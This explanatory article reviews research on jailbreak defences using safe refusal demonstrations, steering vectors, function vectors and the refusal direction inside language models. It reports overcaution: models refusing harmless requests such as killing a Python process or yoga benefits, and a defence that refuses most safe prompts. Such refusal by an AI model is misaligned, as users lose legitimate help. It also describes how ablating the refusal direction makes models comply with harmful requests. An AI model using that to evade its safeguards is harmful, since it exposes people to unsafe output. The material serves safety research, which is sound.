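# Steering hidden states with safe demonstration examples in large language models: mechanism, evidence and limits

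## Hidden states, safe examples and two ways to use them

Safe demonstrations are examples of refusal that a developer shows to a language model before the user's question. Each one pairs a harmful request with an answer that declines it. Several models refuse harmful requests more often when the prompt includes one or two of these examples, so the examples are a low-effort defence against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse). A developer can also run the examples through the model ahead of time, condense the resulting hidden states (the numbers the model computes internally) into a single vector, and add that vector to the model's hidden states later, without putting any examples in the prompt.

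### Tokens, layers and attention heads

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design. The model first converts each token into a list of numbers, which a series of layers then revises in turn. The list for one token at one layer is that token's hidden state, or activation, at that layer. In models of ordinary size, it contains thousands of numbers.

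The revising works by addition. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule in one line:

hidden state after layer ℓ = hidden state before layer ℓ + attention output + feed-forward output

The feed-forward part processes each token separately. Only attention moves information from one token to another, so any influence an example has on a later question must pass through it.

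Each layer has many attention heads that run in parallel. For the current token, a head computes one weight for that token and one for every token before it, and these weights sum to 1. To set the weights, the head computes a "query" from the current token and a "key" from each token it can read, and a better match between query and key gives a larger weight. The head then multiplies the hidden state at each of those positions by a learned matrix, scales the result by the weight, and adds everything up. In the notation of Ferrando and colleagues, the output at position i is Σ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W, summed over all positions j up to i, where xⱼ is the hidden state at position j, aᵢⱼ is the weight and W is the head's matrix. The model adds this output to the current token's hidden state. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the head's job as retrieval from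 previous tokens.

An example can affect only the tokens after it, because attention heads take no information from later tokens. The first token of the reply comes from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, which a final matrix converts into next-token probabilities after the last layer. If the model is about to start with "Sorry" when it would otherwise have started with "Sure", that hidden state is different.

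### Learning from examples in the prompt

In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. If a prompt gives three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the model will usually give the French for the fourth. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, write the general layout as [x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x], where each numbered x is an example input, each y is its answer, and the last x is the new input. They apply this layout to safety and call it in-context defence. Their examples need not share a topic with the user's question, because the model picks up the manner of answering from them.

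Here is an invented prompt with two safe demonstrations. The first request, x₁, is "How can I read my neighbour's post without her noticing?" and its answer, y₁, is "I can't help with that. Her post is private." The second request, x₂, is "Write a text message that looks like it comes from my uncle's bank, so he sends me his password." Its answer, y₂, is "I can't help with tricking someone out of a password." The prompt ends with the actual question, x, which is "How can I copy my flatmate's door key behind his back?" The model receives all five pieces as one sequence of tokens and continues it. While the model processes x, its attention heads can draw on the hidden states of both refusals.

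### Adding a vector

The other tool needs no examples at the moment of use. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, write the common form as

A′ = A + αz

where A is the hidden state at some layer, z is the steering vector and α is a number that sets the strength. Suppose a hidden state had only three entries, (0.2, −1.0, 0.5), with z = (0, 1, 0) and α = 2. The steered hidden state would be (0.2, 1.0, 0.5), and the remaining layers would carry on from that. If the middle entry happened to go with refusing, the model would now be more likely to refuse. Real steering vectors usually spread over many entries at once.

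Researchers usually compute z by averaging the hidden states from text that shows the wanted behaviour, doing the same for text that does not, and taking the difference. The refusal direction, for example, is the difference between average hidden states on harmful and on harmless requests. Steering is appealing partly because it usually needs less data than conventional fine-tuning, leaves the model's parameters unchanged and adds little computation at run time (*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2026).

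Heyman and Vandeputte use "prompt steering" for instructions or examples in the prompt, while *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses "steering" only for vectors injected into the model. Below, "steering vector" always means an injected vector.

### The two routes

On the prompt route, the developer leaves both refusals in the invented prompt, and the model processes them together with each user's question. On the vector route, the developer runs many prompts full of such refusals through the model beforehand, records its internal activations, and averages them into one vector. *SAFEINFER* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues), for instance, sums the average outputs of selected attention heads. At run time, the model receives only the question about the key, and the software adds the vector to the model's hidden states.

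Wei and colleagues point out that the prompt route works through an ordinary conversation interface, without access to the weights or the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model. A company that rents a model from someone else can therefore use it. The vector route requires access to the model's internals, both to read hidden states when making the vector and to alter them on every run. In practice, that means using a model with downloadable weights or getting the cooperation of whoever hosts it.

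The two methods also add overhead in different places. Examples in the prompt take up tokens in every request. The overhead is small for two short refusals. Wei and colleagues measured about 2% more running time on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and under 1% more on GPT-4. Long examples, however, can fill the context window. In the same experiments, models with a 4,096-token limit had room for at most 15 demonstrations of harmful compliance, and one had room for only 10 because of its long system message.

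A vector adds no tokens. Most of the work is done beforehand and can be modest. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) reports that its own method takes about 15 minutes of preparation and no GPU memory beyond what the model already needs. That figure probably understates the work, since someone also has to find a layer and a strength α that work. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* cites several studies in which steering was fragile and very sensitive to the strength, and one fixed strength often gave poor results across different inputs.

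The vector may not be equivalent to the examples in the prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte ran the same reply through a model with and without the steering text in front of it, then subtracted one set of hidden states from the other to isolate what the prompt contributed. In Llama-3.2-3B, with prompts that pushed the model towards flattery, this difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. A constant vector pushes equally hard at every token where the software adds it. The experiment tested flattery rather than refusal, so it doesn't settle the question for safe demonstrations, but the vector and the examples could well produce similar refusal rates by different means.

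### Two numbers for one defence

The standard score for a defence is the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer. If 100 harmful prompts produce 20 unsafe answers, the rate is 20%, and lower is safer. The rate doesn't count refusals of harmless requests, so a model that refuses everything, even a request for a soup recipe, scores 0%.

A second score is therefore needed for over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked Llama 2 how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), and the model declined to explain how to harm "any living being, including a Python process".

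The figures below are made up. They suppose 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests for each setup.

| Setup | Attack success rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30% | 3% |
| Refuse everything | 0% | 100% |
| Defence A | 5% | 6% |
| Defence B | 4% | 45% |

Refusing every request gives the lowest attack success rate and Defence B the second lowest, but hardly anyone would want to use either. Defence A's attack success rate is only one percentage point higher than Defence B's, and it keeps the model useful.

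Defence B is realistic. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven defences on six open models. One of them, Self-Defend, has the model examine the request before it answers. On Mistral-7B, it cut the share of unsafe prompts that the model failed to reject from 28% to 1%, but raised outright refusals of safe but alarming-sounding prompts from 0.4% to 80.8%. Accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems also fell from 55% to 1%. Neither of the two scores would have shown that drop, so performance on ordinary tasks should be measured as well.

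Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between over-refusal and compliance with harmful prompts across 21 open models (r = −0.032), so one rate can't be used to estimate the other. On one benchmark, a model called Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of the harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B kept both figures under 1%. These results compare different models. Within a single model, strengthening a defence may well improve one score and worsen the other, so both have to be measured in the same setup.

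### Who decides what counts as a refusal

Both scores depend on sorting thousands of answers into refusals and the rest. The cheaper method searches each answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts every answer without one as a successful attack. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) used 30 such phrases on about 215,000 answers, at no cost and with the same result on every rerun. The other method gives the request and the answer to a second language model with written grading instructions. This judge can consider the content, but it costs more and makes its own errors.

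Phrase matching can mistake refusals for successful attacks and compliant answers for refusals. "Let's talk about something nicer" contains no stock refusal phrase, so it counts as a successful attack. The list that Wei and colleagues used includes "never" and "illegal", so a fully compliant answer that warns the reader never to get caught would count as a refusal. They knew the method was unreliable, so they added a judge model and had people settle the conflicts.

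*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) scored eight kinds of attack both ways and got very different success rates, averaging 68.3% by phrase matching and 26.8% by a judge model. For attacks that translate the request into a less common language, the figures were 96.0% and 2.7%. Of 50 final answers checked from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English, which neither refused the request nor helped with it. The judge allows for such answers. It gives a refusal zero, rates any other answer from 1 to 5 for how specific it is and from 1 to 5 for how convincing it is, rescales the total to run from 0 to 1, and counts only scores above 0.5 as successes. An evasive answer rated 2 and 3 therefore scores 0.375 and fails.

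The measured success rate also depends on the number of tries. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2. With one answer per request, there were no successes by either phrase matching or the judge. With 100 answers per request, and a request counted as a success if at least one answer passed, the rate was 100% by phrase matching and 50% by the judge.

Judge models are not fully reliable. Banerjee and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts matched human ones in more than 93% of the cases they sampled. But Al Hasan and Biswas compared two judge models and found near-perfect agreement on over-refusal (r = 0.990) and much weaker agreement on harmful compliance (r = 0.356), mostly because of answers that help a little or help after a disclaimer. Over-refusal rates are therefore easier to compare across studies than attack success rates.

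Phrase matching has a further problem when used with safe demonstrations. If every example starts with "I'm sorry", the model may pick up both the phrase and the behaviour, or only the phrase, and counting how often the phrase appears doesn't show which happened.

### Three claims

Research on safe demonstrations contains three claims that need different evidence.

1. Safe examples in the prompt change what the model outputs.
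2. Safe examples in the prompt change the model's hidden states.
3. That change in hidden states causes the change in outputs.

Comparing scores on the same questions with and without the examples is enough to support the claim about outputs. This requires no access to the model's internals.

Any extra text before a question, even a paragraph about gardening, changes the hidden states that come after it, so a change alone is easy to show. It becomes interesting when it is more specific, such as a shift along the refusal direction that harmless text of the same length does not produce.

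The causal claim is trivially true if it means only that some change in hidden states is responsible, because the weights stay fixed and the examples can affect the answer only through hidden states. The open question is whether a specific change is responsible, in a particular direction, at particular layers and through particular heads. Measuring the shift and the refusals side by side cannot settle this, since both could result from something else the examples do, so testing it requires changing the hidden state directly. One test keeps the examples in the prompt, resets the suspected part of the hidden state to its value without them, and checks whether the extra refusals disappear. The reverse test copies that part into a run without examples and checks whether refusals appear.

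Researchers call this kind of swap activation patching. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) used it in *What Drives Representation Steering?* to trace how steering vectors for refusal take effect. In a related test, they froze all attention weights during steering and performance dropped by only 8.83%, so most of the vectors' effect does not depend on changing which tokens the attention heads read from. This is causal evidence about injected vectors, but it does not show that examples in a prompt work the same way. More generally, a successful steering vector shows only that changing the hidden states can produce refusals.

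## How examples in a prompt change the hidden states of a later question

Examples in a prompt can affect the hidden states of a later question only through attention. The output of a single attention head is exactly a weighted average of its output from the question alone and its output from the examples alone. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Vectors*, derive this for demonstrations in a prompt, as the basis for a steering method. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) had already derived it for prefixes, which are trained vectors placed before the input, where examples would otherwise go.

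### The attention split

Take the invented prompt with two refusals, and suppose the model is processing the last token of the question about the flatmate's key. The match between that token's query and the key of token j gives a score sⱼ. The head turns the score into a weight by taking exp(sⱼ), which is always positive, and dividing by the sum of these numbers over all the tokens it can read. Write vⱼ for what the head would output if it put all its weight on token j (this is the xⱼW of the earlier formula). Then

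output = Σ exp(sⱼ) vⱼ / Σ exp(sⱼ)

where both sums run over every token up to the current one.

Now sort those tokens into two groups, examples and question. Let E be the sum of exp(sⱼ) over the example tokens and Q the same sum over the question tokens. The denominator is E + Q, and the numerator also falls into two parts. Multiplying and dividing each part by its own group's total changes nothing, and gives

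output = Q/(E + Q) × [Σ exp(sⱼ) vⱼ / Q, over the question] + E/(E + Q) × [Σ exp(sⱼ) vⱼ / E, over the examples]

Inside each square bracket the weights add up to 1 again, so each bracket is exactly what the head would output if that group were all it could read. With w = E/(E + Q), the share of attention that falls on the examples, the formula becomes

output = (1 − w) × (output from the question alone) + w × (output from the examples alone)

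Liu and colleagues use α for the question's share, so their α is 1 − w. Another way to write the same thing is

output = question alone + w × (examples alone − question alone)

The examples pull the output along a straight line towards their own value, and w is the fraction of the distance covered.

Suppose that, along one direction, an attention head would output 1 from the question alone and 6 from the examples alone. If the weight on the examples, w, is 0.2, the output is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.0, which is 1.0 higher than without the examples. If a longer question that would still give 1 on its own reduces w to 0.05, the output is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 6 = 1.25, so the same examples raise it by only 0.25, a quarter as much.

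The split also shows how examples differ from a steering vector. A steering vector adds αz and leaves the rest of the hidden state unchanged, whereas examples add to the head's output and scale down the question's contribution. The head also recomputes both w and the mix of example tokens it draws on at each token. This fits the uneven effect that Heyman and Vandeputte measured with their flattery prompts.

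In the first layer, the "question alone" term is the same as in a run without examples, at least in models that encode only the distance between tokens. In GPT-2 and other models that number positions from the start, putting text before the question also changes the question's own inputs. From the second layer on, the question's hidden states already carry some influence from the examples, so the queries, keys and values that go into the formula differ from those of a run without examples. The formula still holds, but its first term changes too. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes the same point for trained prefixes. Within any one layer, a prefix scales down all the attention weights on the content by the same factor and keeps their ratios, but those ratios match the original model's only at the lowest layer with a prefix.

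The drift is large enough to change attention patterns substantially in deep language models. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured these changes in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* and found that they grew with the length of the prefix. Some earlier work held that a prefix can only add a bias to a head's output and can't change which parts of the input the head attends to. Wang, Chen and colleagues accept this for shallow models. The split therefore describes the effect on one head in one layer. The effect on the final answer builds up over many layers, each starting from states that the previous one altered.

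### Length, position and similarity

If every token had the same score, w would be the examples' share of the tokens. With 100 example tokens and 400 others it would be 0.2, and with 1,900 others it would be 0.05, the two values in the worked case. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove this in *LaPA²* for short control prefixes such as "A positive text:". They also show that with real scores, which aren't equal, the share still falls roughly in proportion to 1/length as long as the prefix's tokens don't outscore the others by an ever-growing factor. The attention they measured followed that curve closely.

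The reply also adds to the text outside the examples, so the examples may receive a smaller share of attention as it grows. Yang and colleagues split generated texts in half and checked each half for the sentiment the prefix was meant to produce. In texts of 256 tokens, 94.3% of first halves and 91.8% of second halves had it. At 512 tokens, the figures were 92.5% and 74.9%. When the researchers raised the prefix's attention scores as the text grew, control improved across six prefix methods and models of up to 13 billion parameters. Loss of attention is therefore a probable cause of the decline, though long texts might also drift for other reasons. Refusals may weaken less than sentiment does, because a model that has started with "I can't help with that" can continue from its own words.

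In most current models, the attention score between a query and a key depends partly on the distance between their tokens, so the same example can get a different weight when it is further away. In *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025), attention to the passage that held the answer fell sharply as the context grew, and accuracy fell with it. Switching off the model's position encoding made both fall faster. An example at the top of a long conversation may therefore have less effect than the same example just before the question, though we can't tell from the split alone how much less.

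Similarity also acts through the scores, and it can outweigh length because the scores are exponentiated. Suppose, in the 100-and-400 case, that the question's query matches the example tokens slightly better, by 0.69 on the score scale. Since exp(0.69) is about 2, each example token counts twice as much. E doubles, w rises from 0.2 to 0.33, and the coordinate rises from 2.0 to about 2.7. The head's learned matrices determine what counts as similar, which may not match a person's idea of a shared topic.

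Adding more examples also raises w, and the question loses whatever attention the examples gain. *MateICL* (2025) hypothesizes that this is why a large number of demonstrations can make performance worse. Wang and colleagues describe the same trade-off for prefixes. A prefix that is long relative to the input may leave the input with too little influence, while a short one has little effect. If safe demonstrations outweighed the input in this way, the model would take less notice of whether the request is actually harmful, which is one way over-refusal can arise.

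The formula holds for any text in front of the question, so it doesn't explain why the shift should be towards refusal. The 6 in the worked case was an assumption. Whether the examples' term points towards refusing depends on what the model has stored at the example tokens and what the head's matrices extract from it. The formula also doesn't describe what later layers do with a coordinate of 2.0 instead of 1. Answering these questions requires studying trained models, and the main evidence comes from experiments with much simpler tasks than refusal.

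### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found that models compress the examples into a compact internal summary that still works without them. They used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the right continuation is "Yellow". They first ran the model on the examples followed by a dummy input, "Plum →", and recorded the hidden state at the final arrow after some number of layers. They then ran the model on "Corn →" with no examples, replaced the arrow's hidden state at the same layer with the recorded one, and ran the remaining layers. The recorded state can't contain anything about corn, because corn wasn't in the first prompt. If the model still answers "Yellow", that single vector must have carried what it needed from the examples.

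Across 18 tasks (translation, verb forms, capitals of countries, simple operations on letters) and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, the procedure kept around 80–90% of the accuracy the models reached with the examples in the prompt. Without the examples or the vector, the models reached 10–20% accuracy. The best layer to cut at was an intermediate one, and it was similar in every model.

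In an ordinary run, the examples remain in the prompt, so later layers could still use them directly. To test whether they do, Hendel and colleagues left the examples for one task in the prompt and injected the vector for another. When the examples turned present-tense verbs into the past tense and the vector was for "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other pairs of tasks, the model performed the injected task 77% and 78% of the time. This suggests that by the middle layers the model relies mainly on the vector that summarizes the examples.

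The tasks were easy, though, and every answer was one token long. Hendel and colleagues acknowledge that harder cases may need more than one vector, and that they don't explain how the model forms or uses the vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) still calls the mechanism poorly understood, and conjectures that the vector is a linear combination of the preceding demonstrations. This would be consistent with the attention split, in which the examples' term is a weighted sum over example tokens.

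### Function vectors

A task vector is a whole hidden state, so it includes information unrelated to the task. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the part that represents the task by examining individual attention heads. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Run the model on many prompts with correct examples of a task, say antonyms, and average each head's output at the last token.
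2. Scramble the examples, so that each word stands next to some other word's answer and the prompt no longer demonstrates anything. Run the model on such a prompt, replace the output of one head with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises. Do this for every head, over many prompts and tasks, and rank the heads by the average rise.
3. Take the top heads and add up their average outputs for the task. The sum is the function vector.
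4. Add this vector to the hidden state at the last token of a new prompt, at a layer about a third of the way up.

In symbols, step 3 is v = Σ ā, where the sum runs over the selected heads and ā is a head's average output on the task. Few heads are needed. Todd and colleagues used 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. They ranked the heads by their effect on the answer, measured with activation patching.

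The table gives average accuracy over six tasks, for prompts with scrambled examples and for prompts with no examples at all.

| Model | Scrambled examples | With vector | No examples | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures cover only questions that the model could answer with proper examples in the prompt, so at 57.5% the vector recovered a bit over half of what the examples achieve. Choosing the heads clearly helps. When Todd and colleagues added the average of the entire hidden state in GPT-J instead, accuracy without examples was only 9.5%. The task-vector experiments reached 80–90%, but Hendel and colleagues overwrote the hidden state instead of adding to it, and they searched for the best layer.

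The vector also works in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with an antonym in 0.3% of cases without the antonym vector and in 67.7% with it. Adding the vector in late layers has far less effect, which suggests that it triggers computation in the layers that follow rather than supplying the answer directly. The selected heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples. If the same holds for safe demonstrations, they would attend more to the refusals than to the harmful requests.

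It has since become less clear how well the summary transfers between prompts. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, computed function vectors for the same relation from three kinds of prompt: English questions, questions in another language, and multiple choice. In four Llama and Qwen models, the vectors for the same relation from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly at right angles. The researchers then steered a prompt that mixed antonyms with French translation, where the word to complete was "salty". The vector from English antonyms raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French prompts favoured the beginnings of French words, and the vector from multiple-choice prompts raised an opening bracket by 53 points. So a function vector carries the format of its examples along with the task. Opiełka and colleagues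 also selected heads whose outputs stay similar across formats, and the resulting vectors raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points in all three cases. These heads are almost entirely different from those used for function vectors, and their vectors usually have a weaker effect when the examples and the steered prompt share a format.

A vector from refusals that all start with "I'm sorry" might likewise represent the apology as much as the decision to decline. A second reason for caution comes from *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024), which tested function vectors on Llama 2-Chat 7B, a model with chat and safety training. The vectors worked well for antonyms, synonyms, capital letters and capital cities, but poorly for making toxic sentences harmless. On a task that called for positive continuations of negative sentences,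 they pushed the model in the wrong direction. These results matched the causal effects of the attention heads. A few heads had a strong effect on the word tasks, while even the top 20 together had little effect on detoxification. Adding the vector at two middle layers improved the results on these broader tasks by up to 21%, so it did contain some useful information.

Refusal may or may not depend on only a few attention heads. The opening words of a refusal are about as predictable as the name of a country's capital, but deciding when to refuse requires a broad judgement of the request. SAFEINFER applies the function-vector method to safe demonstrations despite this uncertainty, so the answer matters in practice.

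### Copying heads

In the rival account, some attention heads attend to an earlier input that resembles the current one and raise the probability of the answer that followed it. This requires no summary of the examples. The idea goes back to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that came after it, so after "Mr Pemberton … Mr" it predicts "Pemberton".

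Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, found a looser version of this in the later layers of several models. They gave the models text-classification examples with consistently wrong labels, such as labelling every vegetable "sport". They read off the model's provisional answer after each layer by applying the final prediction step early. Correct and wrong labels gave nearly the same accuracy up to a certain layer, after which accuracy kept rising with correct labels and fell with wrong ones. In GPT-J, the split came between layers 13 and 14 of 28 on nearly all the datasets.

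The late attention heads were responsible. With wrong labels, GPT-J got 37.4% right. Switching off its attention heads after layer 16 raised this to 47.6%, while switching off the feed-forward parts of the same layers raised it only to 38.0%. To find individual heads, Halawi and colleagues scored each one by how much it attended to the labels of examples in the same class as the current input, minus its average attention to the labels of other classes. When the input was "beet", a high-scoring head attended to the labels after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale". The outputs of the top five heads, about 1% of the total, strongly favoured the wrong label over the right one. Those of five random heads did not, on average.

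Removing the five heads closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correctly and incorrectly labeled examples across 14 datasets, and reduced accuracy only slightly when the labels were correct. Halawi and colleagues had chosen the heads using one toy dataset, yet the effect carried over to others. When only half of the examples had wrong labels, the same removal closed just 15.1% of the gap. Copying is therefore part of what the models do with examples, but probably not the largest part.

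Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top heads of each kind were mostly different, and in seven of the models they didn't overlap at all. But heads that score high on one measure tend to score fairly high on the other, so removing induction heads can also remove some of the function-vector mechanism. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the removal while sparing the top heads of the other kind. Removing function-vector heads still seriously reduced accuracy on tasks with ten examples. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads had about as little effect as removing random ones. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads during training, but the reverse never happened.

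That favours the summary account for ordinary tasks, but the argument has a gap. Yin and Steinhardt identified induction heads by running the models on repeated strings of random tokens, which picks out heads that match identical tokens. The heads that Halawi and colleagues found match by category, and such heads might not score high on that test. Function-vector heads also attend to the examples' answers, so the two accounts may partly describe the same heads.

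### A refusal example on another topic

Neither account comes from experiments on refusals, but both can be applied to the invented prompt, where the examples concern a neighbour's post and a bank password and the question concerns a door key. (A Bayesian account, which treats the examples as evidence about the kind of conversation under way, is a separate proposal.)

If the model builds a summary of the demonstrations, their topic should matter little. The two refusals leave a state that triggers declining, and the model can form this state without knowing the question, so the push to decline should be about as strong for the key question as for another question about post. However, two refusals of harmful requests fit both "decline" and "decline if the request is harmful". Only a summary of the first rule would also push the model to refuse a request for a soup recipe. Function vectors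 show that a summary can be conditional, like the second rule, because the antonym vector produces a different word for each input. Adding a benign demonstration, in which the assistant helps with something harmless, would rule out the first rule.

On the copying account, the refusals' influence depends on what the heads treat as similar. If they match by topic, the key question resembles neither example much, and the refusals should have less influence than they would on a question about post. If they match by harmfulness or deceit, the question resembles both examples and the refusals should carry over. Matching of this second kind is plausible, given that the heads in GPT-J connected "beet" with "garlic". But when every example ends in a refusal, the heads have no other answer to copy, so even a poor match pushes the model towards refusing, and similarity only affects the size of w.

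A higher refusal rate on off-topic questions is therefore compatible with both accounts. A mixed prompt gives slightly more information. It could contain one refusal about bank fraud and one helpful answer about labelling spare keys, followed by the question about the flatmate's key. The model should help if it copies by topic, but refuse if it copies by harmfulness or uses a conditional summary.

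To separate those two explanations, an experimenter could use the dummy input from the task-vector work. They would record the hidden state at the end of a prompt that contains the refusals and a dummy question, then insert it into a run that contains only the question about the key. If the refusals act through a summary in that state, the model should now refuse more often. If they act through late heads that copy from the examples, refusals shouldn't increase, because this run has no examples to copy from. A harmful dummy question could itself cause the refusal, and with a harmless one, the state may already represent a decision to help by the layer where the experimenter records it. The test would therefore need both kinds of dummy question, several layers, and a control run with the same dummy question but no refusals before it.

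## Refusal and harmfulness as directions inside the model

A hidden state is safer, for a given request, if the later layers turn it into a safer answer. No single change makes every hidden state safer, because the safe response to a harmful request is usually a refusal, while the safe response to someone asking for a soup recipe is the recipe. Researchers therefore choose a specific direction and measure how far along it a hidden state lies. For a direction r̂ of length 1 and a hidden state h, this reading is the dot product h · r̂. A refusal reading tracks whether the model is about to refuse, and a harmfulness reading tracks whether it represents the request as harmful. Safe demonstrations could change either reading.

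### The refusal direction

Most later work builds on Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded hidden states at the tokens that the chat format inserts between the instruction and the reply. For each of these tokens, at each layer, they computed a difference in means:

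r = (mean hidden state on harmful instructions) − (mean hidden state on harmless instructions)

This gives one candidate direction per token and layer. They considered only candidates that made the model refuse harmless instructions when added and barely changed its behaviour on those instructions when removed. Of these, they kept the one whose removal most suppressed refusal on 32 other harmful instructions.

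Adding the direction r means replacing each token's hidden state h with h + r at the layer where r came from. Projecting it out means replacing h with h − (h · r̂) r̂ at every layer and every token, where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. For example, if h = (2, 1) and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), the reading h · r̂ is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Projecting out subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose reading is 0. If r has length 3, adding it to the original h gives (3.8, 3.4), whose reading is 5.

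The experiments covered 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues measured attack success rates for some of them on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. The middle columns below show results with each model's default system prompt.

| Model | Direction intact | Direction removed | Removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
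| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's default system prompt contains safety guidelines, and it prevented most unsafe answers even when the model could no longer represent the refusal direction. This matters for any defence that works through the prompt, because it shows that text in a prompt can make answers safer without the refusal direction, at least in Llama 2. When Arditi and colleagues gave the same guidelines to Qwen 7B, its rate of unsafe answers fell only from 79.2% to 75.5%.

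To test the effect of adding the direction, they measured the log-odds that the reply begins with a typical refusal token, where 0 means even odds. They used only harmless instructions that started below 0. With the direction added, the average rose above 0 in all 13 models, from 0.13 in Llama 3 70B (a probability of about 53%) to 7.68 in Llama 3 8B (over 99.9%). These figures slightly overstate the effect, because a direction had to produce a positive score to be chosen. The refusal token for Llama 3 is also "I", which can begin many other answers. But full answers also changed. Gemma 7B, asked for three health benefits of yoga, declined because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

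Removing the direction had little effect on general knowledge and reasoning tests in most models. But on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, accuracy fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 percentage points. Arditi and colleagues suggest this happened because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse.

### Harmfulness as a separate direction

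The model is about to refuse harmful instructions, so they differ from harmless ones in both harmfulness and refusal. A difference in means can't separate the two, and Arditi and colleagues say their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes harmfulness from refusal by studying cases where models mistakenly accept harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. At the last token of the user's instruction, the hidden states of accepted harmful requests were close to those of refused harmful requests, so the states grouped by harmfulness. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat-format markers, they were closer to those of accepted harmless requests, so the states grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. The harmfulness direction is the difference between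 the mean hidden states of harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the instruction.

Zhao and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similar value, 0.16, for GPT-OSS, a newer open model from OpenAI. But the angle depends on the layer. *HARC* (2026) finds that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

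Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse harmless requests, so a refusal alone doesn't show that the two play different roles. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked models whether a request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a request to make a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

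That result is limited because the refusal direction might favour the word "No" regardless of how harmful the model judges the cake request to be. The same test with a request to make a bomb is more informative. The model answered "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No". If the direction had made the request seem more harmful, it should have reinforced "Certainly". It seems instead to push towards negative or declining words, largely regardless of how harmful the request is. But "No" is an answer to the question, so the test doesn't show how much the direction represents a decision to decline rather than the usual wording of a refusal.

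The separation between harmfulness and refusal helps explain why jailbreaks work in different ways. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which some disguised requests lowered the harmfulness reading, while others left it high and lowered only the refusal reading. Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely changed the models' internal recognition of harm.

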